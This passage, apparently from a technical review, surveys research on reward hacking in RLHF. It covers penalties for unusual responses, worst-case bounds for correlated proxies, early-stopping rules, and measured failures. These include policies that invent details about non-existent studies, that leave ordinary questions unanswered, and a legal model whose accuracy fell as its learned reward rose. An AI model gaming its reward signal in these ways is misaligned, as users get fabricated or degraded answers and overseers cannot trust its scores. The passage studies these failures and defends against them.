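Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this for best-of-N selection, in which a system generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. On unusual responses the prediction is worse, and they subtract the prediction error from the score. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B with 512 candidates, on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH-500) and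 a set of hard reasoning tasks (BBH-Hard):

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BBH-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model minus prediction error | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Prediction error alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

On the last two benchmarks, ignoring the reward model altogether worked best. Picking the most typical response may therefore account for much of the gain. The theory covers a simplified linear setting, and nothing ensures that the lowered score stays below the true reward.

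Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, apply a similar idea during training. Across four language models and 15 datasets, they found that responses that exploited the reward model were outliers in its internal representation. They penalise such outliers and suggest stopping training when the share of outliers grows. Neither method would catch an error on a response that looks typical.

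### The worst reward that correlates with the proxy

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that the learned reward, or proxy, has a known correlation r with the true reward on the states and actions that a reference policy visits. They then train a policy to do well under the worst-case reward with that correlation.

The worst case has a closed form. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference policy's behaviour. The true reward is then r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times something uncorrelated with the proxy, and an adversary may choose that something. The result is

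```
gain over the reference ≥ r·P − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − P²)
```

Here P is the trained policy's average proxy reward, χ² measures how far that policy's occupancy measure has moved from the reference policy's, and the gain is in standard deviations of the true reward.

A variant of the three-action problem shows why the second term is needed. Suppose the reference policy takes the actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001. The proxy (1, 0.8, 1) now has a correlation of 0.95 with the true reward, yet it rates the worst action equal to the best. The formula guarantees a gain of at least 0.93 standard deviations for always taking the first action, but the worst case for always taking the third is a loss of 8.7.

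The guarantee covers only policies that stay within the states the reference policy sometimes visits. Elsewhere the assumption doesn't constrain the reward, so the worst case has no lower limit. The correlation is also unknown in practice, so Liu, Sun and Zheng tried several values and kept the one that gave the best worst-case return. The values they kept ranged from 0.3 for traffic control to 0.9 for insulin dosing.

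They tested five problems, including one with a language model, and trained each policy with five random seeds. Their policies had better worst-case returns than those of ORPO, an earlier method that penalises the same kind of distance, and their true returns were competitive. The worst-case advantage is unsurprising, because their method optimises that figure directly. Some policies visited states that the reference never did, and they excluded those runs from the evaluation.

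### How often proxies fail

How often the failure that all these methods guard against occurs has to be measured, and the broadest evidence comes from small environments. Karwowski and colleagues used grid worlds, trees and random MDPs with up to 512 states. In each environment they drew two random rewards, called one of them true, and made ten proxies by mixing the two in different proportions. They then optimised each proxy under increasing pressure. The true return fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of experiments, out of 30,400 data points. That figure includes falls of any size and leaves out proxies that led to a poor policy without any fall.

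They also derived a rule for stopping in time. It needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the true and learned rewards, ignoring components that do not affect how policies compare. At each step of training, divide the gain in learned return by the distance that the occupancy measure moves. Stop when

```
gain per unit of distance < sin(θ) × length of the learned reward
```

If a step makes an angle ω with the learned reward, the gain per unit of distance is cos(ω) times the reward's length. The worst allowed reward makes an angle of ω + θ with the step, so the return under that reward falls once ω + θ exceeds 90 degrees, which is when cos(ω) < sin(θ). With θ = 30 degrees, training stops when a step gains less than half as much as a step of the same length along the learned reward.

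The rule prevented the fall in every experiment but reduced the reward by 10% to 44% on average, depending on the environment. If the true angle is larger than θ, the guarantee no longer holds.

The evidence from language models is mixed. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters against reward models of similar size, with a KL penalty. They used two larger reward models as a stand-in for true quality. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the gain in learned reward was not reflected in the larger models' scores. Yet measured quality levelled off, falling at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak.

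Large changes in behaviour did not show up in the average. Policies trained on one reward model invented details about non-existent studies, towns and companies in 97% to 100% of test questions, though they had already done so in 83% to 95% before this training. Policies trained on another reward model left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%.

Other models got much worse. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose learned reward rose during training while its accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. It went from right to wrong on 141 questions and from wrong to right on four. Its answers became longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. A small average distance from the reference policy does not guarantee safety, since accuracy on a smaller test set had already dropped from 50% to 33% between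 steps 15 and 45 of 476, while the KL divergence from the starting policy was still below 0.01.

When a policy is optimized against an imperfect proxy, the true reward may rise and then fall, but *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that it may also improve steadily or decline immediately. Better test scores for the reward model are not enough to tell which will happen. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reward models that reason before scoring do better on validation tasks, but this advantage shrinks and often reverses when the models are used to train a policy.

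### Does the worst case condemn good data?

Critics of worst-case tests can point out that true reward did not fall in four-fifths of the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues. Their stopping rule reduced the reward in many runs that would have gone well without it. A test that rejects a dataset because of one conceivable reward function could waste effort in the same way.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* gives the objection a theoretical basis. Its analysis covers one-step decisions and policies that are exponential in a weighted sum of features, trained by following exact gradients. An output whose learned reward is below the starting policy's average generally does not gain probability, so errors that leave it below average usually do no harm. Errors on improbable outputs matter little as well, if training is short. Suppose that the learned and true rewards differ by at most Δ, and only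 on outputs with a total starting probability of p. After training for time T, the resulting policies differ by at most ε in total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any event, provided that

```
p ≤ 2ε / ( Δ · exp(10 B² T) )
```

where B is the length of the longest feature vector. With B, T and Δ all equal to 1 and ε = 0.01, p must be below about one in a million. Doubling the training time lowers this to about one in 24 billion. The theorem therefore supports the objection only for brief training or extremely rare errors.

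Optimisation favours high-scoring outputs, including overrated ones. In the trivia experiment, where the optimisation pressure was β = 4, a wrong answer that starts with a probability of 3.1% becomes as likely as the right one if the judge scores it 0.86 higher. On BBH-Hard, the accuracy of best-of-N selection peaked at 17.3% and fell to 1.7% with 512 candidates, even though the reward model stayed the same.

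Both sides agree that an error does harm when training can reach it, and that this depends on the output's starting probability, the size of the error and the amount of optimisation. The unpenalised worst case assumes unlimited optimisation, so it counts errors that a short, penalised run would never reach. Random test labels, however, miss errors that training will reach.

The evidence therefore favours testing at the optimisation pressure developers plan to use, using labelled outputs from a policy already trained on the current reward. It also shows that rare errors can ruin a model that passes ordinary checks. It doesn't show how often a worst-case test raises a false alarm, because none of these language-model experiments ran one on its training data.
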